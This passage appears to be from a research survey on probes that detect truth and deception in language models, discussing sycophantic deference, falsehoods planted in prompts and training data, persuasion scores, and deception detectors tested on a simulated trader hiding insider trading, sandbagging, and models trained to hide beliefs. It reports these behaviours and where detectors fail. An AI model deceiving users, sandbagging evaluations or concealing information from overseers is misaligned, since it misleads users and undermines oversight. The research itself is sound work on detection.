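A model that reasoned perfectly would now answer D and believe it. If the expert were right only 30% of the time, A would remain the best answer, at 51%. Whether a change is excessive therefore depends on the model's initial confidence and the user's reliability.

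Ying and colleagues would label the switch to D a sycophantic lie. Their users claim to be professors or researchers with relevant expertise, and one of their filters keeps any answer that the model first gave with a probability above 50%. Another filter, which gave similar results, keeps only questions that the model first answered correctly. But a model can be unsure of a correct answer, and if it then defers to a claimed expert, the new answer can be a sincere mistake.

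If the model kept its original view in every case, the AUROC of 0.55 means that the factual probes failed to detect its lies. If it changed its view every time, the labels are wrong, and a probe that scored both kinds of answer as true correctly tracked the model's judgement. A mixture of the two could also produce this figure. The probe fitted on the sycophancy data doesn't show which explanation is right, because a model could keep a trace of the conflict with its earlier answer even after changing its view.

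Pandey's labels avoid this assumption because they record whether the user's claim is wrong. But they don't record whether the model knew it was wrong, so they also can't show that a model agreed against its own judgement.

A better experiment would use only false claims that the model firmly rejects in neutral questions but accepts when a user makes them. Researchers could then ask a follow-up question that depends on the same fact. For example, if the user claimed that Sydney is Australia's capital, they could ask which city to visit to see the country's parliament. A model that had agreed only out of deference should still say Canberra, while one that had updated its belief should be more likely to say Sydney. The follow-up would also need a version in which a private grader sees the answer instead of the user, because a deferential model might keep its later answers consistent with the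 user's error.

Researchers could also vary the stated reliability of the source and compare a frozen probe's scores only in runs where the model gave the same false answer. If the model were agreeing without changing its judgement, the score for that answer should stay low regardless of reliability. If it were updating its judgement, the score should rise with reliability. This would work only if the probe follows the model's judgement and not confident wording, so researchers would first need to test it on sources that sound equally confident but have different records of accuracy.

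## Manipulation: planted falsehoods and deceptive answers

Manipulation can start outside a language model, when someone feeds it false text that it then repeats to users, or inside it, when the model misleads a user about something it has got right. A truth probe might help with either problem, but it would have to track something different in each.

### False text in the prompt

If someone plants a falsehood in the prompt, a probe that tracks context will score it as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, found that ordinary truth probes come close to this. They chose 24 false claims, ranging from plausible recent news to an inverse cube law of gravity. For each claim, they had Claude write 20 system prompts and kept the most convincing. They fitted a probe on general knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The probe usually scored the planted claim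 as true and the real fact as false, except with the most blatant falsehoods. But the model often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it, so a high score didn't mean that the model firmly believed the claim.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, got a different result with the smaller Qwen3-8B. They stated a false fact in a tagged part of the system prompt and read the middle layers with a Jacobian lens, which translates activations into the words they tend to make the model output. Words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared far more often than when the prompt contained no fact, so these activations carried a sign that the claim was false. The prompts may explain the difference, since Slocum and colleagues chose theirs to be persuasive, but the models and methods also differed.

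A probe that follows memory would label the planted claim false, but it would also label correct news false, such as the report that Burundi's political capital is now Gitega. Suppose a system retrieves 1,000 documents. Fifty contain planted claims that contradict the model's memory, 150 correct a memory that is out of date, and the other 800 agree with memory. An alarm that flags 90% of the conflicting documents and none of the others would flag 45 planted documents and 135 corrections. Its precision, the share of flagged documents that are planted, is 45/180, or 25%, so deleting every flagged document would remove three corrections for each planted document.

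A more sensitive probe wouldn't improve the alarm's precision. An alarm that caught every conflict would flag 50 planted documents and 150 corrections, so its precision would still be 25%. It would also miss a planted claim if the model's memory contained nothing on the subject or already contained the same error.

To do better, the operator needs information that isn't in the model. One kind is the reliability of the source. Suppose 40 of the planted documents, but only 20 of the corrections, come from sites with no record of accuracy, and the operator acts only on alarms from those sites. Another is an outside check of each flagged claim, for example against an official register. The table assumes that this check is right nine times out of ten:

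| What the operator acts on | Planted documents caught (of 50) | Corrections wrongly rejected (of 150) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm | 45 | 135 | 25% |
| Alarms from sites with no record of accuracy | 36 | 18 | 67% |
| Alarms that an outside check confirms | about 41 | about 14 | 75% |

Using the source's record raises precision but misses more planted documents. In this example, the outside check is more precise and misses fewer, and the alarm reduces the number of documents to check from 1,000 to 180. The check has to be independent, because ten articles that copied the same forged entry are no better evidence than one. A source probe could also show whether the model's answer came from the document, but not whether the document was forged.

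Evidence of reliability also has to come from outside the document, since anyone can claim to be an expert. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) took 920 questions about pictures that 11 models had all answered correctly, and asked them again with a message arguing for a wrong answer. In one case, a self-described "seasoned data scientist" insisted that a flying bird was sitting. Average accuracy fell to 51.3% with messages from supposed experts and to 50.9% with messages that just repeated the falsehood. The models varied widely. With the supposed experts, Gemini 2.5 Pro still got 93.8% right, while GPT-4o-mini got 16.7%.

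### Measuring how far a text moves the answer

Another approach ignores the probe and measures the text's effect on the model's answers. The targeted persuasion score, which Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, compares the probabilities a model gives to possible answers with and without the text:

score = W(without the text, target) − W(with the text, target).

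The target is a distribution the researcher chooses, such as 100% on "Sydney". *W* is the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability moved multiplied by the distance it moves.

In the simplest version, every other answer is at distance 1 from the target answer, so the score is the rise in the target's probability. If a forged entry raises "Sydney" from 5% to 65%, the distance falls from 0.95 to 0.35 and the score is 0.60. The score ranges from −1, when the text moves all the probability off the target, to 1, when it moves all the probability onto it.

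Other versions treat some wrong answers as closer to the target than others. For film ratings from 0 to 9, the distance between two ratings is their difference divided by 9. Suppose the target is 9 and a review moves all of a model's probability from 3 to 6. The distance to the target falls from 6/9 to 3/9, and the score is 0.33, even though the model still gives the target rating no probability.

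The score can show influence that doesn't appear in the model's top answer. Nguyen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models nine positive reviews and one negative one. The negative review had more influence at the beginning or end of the list than in the middle. This pattern appeared in the scores but not in the ratings the models gave.

A shift in the model's probabilities doesn't by itself show manipulation, because the formula doesn't account for whether the text is true or why someone wrote it. An accurate report that raised the probability of "Gitega" from 5% to 65% would also score 0.60. Nguyen and colleagues used the score to test whether expert definitions helped a model label political texts, where the aim is to move the model towards the experts' labels. A manipulative text can also score zero. If the model already gave "Sydney" a probability of 100% as the capital of Australia, a forged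 entry confirming it couldn't raise that probability.

The score is also limited because it needs a fixed list of possible answers. The experiments measured only the probability of the next token, so the score may not distinguish two answers that begin with the same token.

### Falsehoods in training data

Comparing a model's answers with and without a document can't reveal a falsehood it learned in training, because its memory supplies the false answer in both cases. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) studied how such falsehoods affect later decisions. They continued training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each false capital. Control models were trained the same way on the true capitals. The falsely trained models assigned a higher probability to the false capital than to the true one 95.8% to 100%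 of the time.

They then tested the models with a guessing game. Each board has eight city cards, including the true capital and the false one. A fixed rule asks the model seven yes/no questions, such as whether the capital of France is one of four named cities, and picks the card that best fits the answers. The model never sees the full board. The table shows results for four of the models:

| Model | Prefers false capital when asked directly | False capital picked in game, control / falsely trained | Game accuracy, control / falsely trained |
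|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100% | 6.9% / 21.3% | 56.5% / 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% / 2.8% | 95.8% / 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% / 13.4% | 88.1% / 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% / 2.7% | 99.4% / 96.1% |

Across all eight models, false training raised the share of games that ended on the false capital by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. The rule partly explains this, because it can correct one wrong answer out of seven. But the effect was also limited in single answers. On questions that separated the two capitals, the smallest Qwen model favoured the false one's side 42.4% of the time, compared with about 27% to 29% for its controls. Traces of the true capital evidently remained in the weights, so what the model appeared to remember depended on how the researchers questioned it.

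Passing a direct test did not guarantee good decisions. With 500 statements per capital, the same small model still preferred the true capital on the direct test in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one.

In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained one model on true statements to correct its earlier training on false ones. The model then preferred the true capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Control models with the same corrective training won 88.4%. But the corrected model rarely picked the false capital. It answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was right, and these unreliable yes/no answers could explain the result without a hidden belief in the falsehood. When the original training had included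 the true statements alongside the false ones, the corrected model won 82.7% of games.

A model trained on false claims can also repeat a misleading story without its original details. Tian and Rizoiu trained a model on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had in fact taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After this training, 15 of the model's 36 answers included the claim that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 1 of 36 after neutral training. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the figure 183, so a search for that number would have missed the other 8.

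The gap between a model's answers and its decisions may depend on the kind of document it was trained on. Slocum and colleagues also planted falsehoods, by training models on 40,000 varied documents per claim, including news articles and textbook passages. The models often used the planted claims when writing code or making rough estimates, which the researchers attribute largely to the variety of the documents. Training on repeated short statements about a capital may mostly teach a model to complete that kind of sentence.

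A truth probe that tracked the model's memory would classify a falsehood planted in training as true, and Slocum and colleagues' ordinary probe mostly did. Likewise, Sutradhar and Roger's lens showed no signs of falsity when a model read the false fact it had been trained on, but did when the model read other false facts.

Slocum and colleagues also fitted a stricter probe on a mixture of planted falsehoods, planted truths and untouched facts, then tested it on a subject it had not seen. It caught most of the planted falsehoods but missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of five about slightly earlier events. Some of its success may have come from the style of the documents, which used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. An operator could detect a changed answer by comparing the model with a copy from before the false training,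 but would still need an outside check to tell a planted falsehood from a correction.

### Probes for deceptive answers

Whether a model is misleading a user depends on more than whether its statements are true. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. This differs from lying, since an actor can knowingly say false things without deceiving anyone, and a careful speaker can deceive without saying anything false.

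Goldowsky-Dill and others at Apollo Research (2025) built some of the best-known deception probes. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), they fitted several kinds of probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They tested the probes on a simulated trader that conceals insider trading and on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation. Logistic regression best distinguished deceptive replies from unrelated text.

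The training data for von Klinski and colleagues' main contrast differs from a truth probe's. They describe placing the same true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest or an instruction to be dishonest. Because the statements are true in both cases, a probe can't separate the two groups by tracking truth and has to detect the effect of the instruction.

The probe averages its scores over a reply and raises an alarm above a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary chat replies. Goldowsky-Dill and others reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies. Cooney repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of whole replies. With the threshold set as the method described, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive replies on a role-playing test.

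Von Klinski and colleagues also put three of Goldowsky-Dill's probes through their persona and formatting tests on Llama 3.3, and through one in which earlier examples made the false answer more likely. The table gives the AUROC for ranking true answers above false ones. The persona test appears twice, with the true answers under the ordinary assistant's prompt and then under the persona's:

| What the probe's training data contrasts | Separate prompts | Same persona prompt | False answer more likely | False answer follows the format |
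|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.170 |
| Characters who tell the truth or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.393 |
| "Yes" and "No" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.956 |

The first probe fell below chance once both answers had the same prompt, which suggests that its good initial score came mostly from the difference between prompts. The probe fitted on characters held up better, perhaps because its training data included actual deceptive replies. The third probe was built from a single pair of answers, and its developers reversed its direction because that worked better in their tests. It did well on the formatting test and badly with separate prompts, the reverse of the other two probes' results.

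Cooney also tested the probe based on instructions, refitting it for each model. On models he had trained to hide a belief, its median AUROC was 0.75, compared with 0.91 when the same base models followed prompts to lie. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, fell from 0.85 to 0.52, where guessing scores 0.5. The probe still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but its threshold no longer separated them. Balanced accuracy was also at chance when a prompt told an unmodified model to know the user's gender and deny it, so training was not the only cause.

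*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar and others, 2025) collects many kinds of lies, some prompted and others produced by training. Cooney reports that both Apollo's method and a classifier based on answers to unrelated follow-up questions had near-chance balanced accuracy in many of the benchmark's settings. The detectors could have failed, or the labels could be wrong. In one setting, a model gives a wrong answer after the user says that the right one would help to build a weapon. There, an automated checker disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checker can also be wrong, but label errors on this scale would lower the score of even a perfect detector.

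### What a lie has to contradict

Low scores across several tests are also hard to interpret because the tests define a lie in different ways. The table adds MASK, an honesty test that Smith and colleagues examine:

| Test | What the false statement contradicts | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Insider trading | earlier messages in which the model received a tip and traded on it | context |
| MASK, with facts provided | a fact in the system prompt, such as a possible security breach | context |
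| *Liars' Bench*, harmful request | the correct answer, which the model gives to harmless versions of the question | memory and world |
| *Liars' Bench*, secret gender | what training taught the model about the user | memory |
| False personas | the assistant's usual answer, kept only if it is correct | memory and world |

None of these tests uses the world as its only standard, but they differ in what a probe has to follow. The trades appear only in the prompt, as does the secret bit in the ally and rival game, so a probe that followed only stored facts would have no basis for classifying answers about what the trader did. A probe that followed only context would have the same problem with a biology question whose answer isn't in the prompt. Either probe could do well by one standard and still have a poor average.

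The context standard also assumes that the model accepts the claims in its prompt. In one MASK example, a secret service agent denies a security breach to the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro's reply included stage directions about the agent's posture and voice, so it may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues told the model to stop role-playing, it almost always dropped the MASK character and identified itself as Gemini.

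The memory standard has the opposite problem, because a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini usually kept claiming to be Qwen even after they told it to stop role-playing. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt had changed the model's belief about its identity. If so, it would be a mistake to label "I am Qwen" a lie, and a probe that scored the statement as sincere would be right. The same problem arises when a model changes its answers under user pressure.

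According to Cooney, *Liars' Bench* counts a statement as a lie if the model disbelieves it in any context. Cooney counts it as a lie only if the model disbelieves it when making the statement. Suppose a model sincerely accepts a forged entry saying that Sydney is Australia's capital, but still answers "Canberra" in other contexts. When it repeats the entry's claim, it is lying under the first definition but only mistaken under the second.

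A true but misleading statement is not a lie. If a manager asked the simulated trader why it bought the shares, it could truthfully say that it had reviewed the market data and leave out the tip. A perfect truth probe would score that reply as true. Smith and colleagues suggest asking follow-up questions and applying a falsehood detector to the answers. If asked directly about the tip, the trader would have to admit it, refuse to answer, or make a false statement that the detector could catch.
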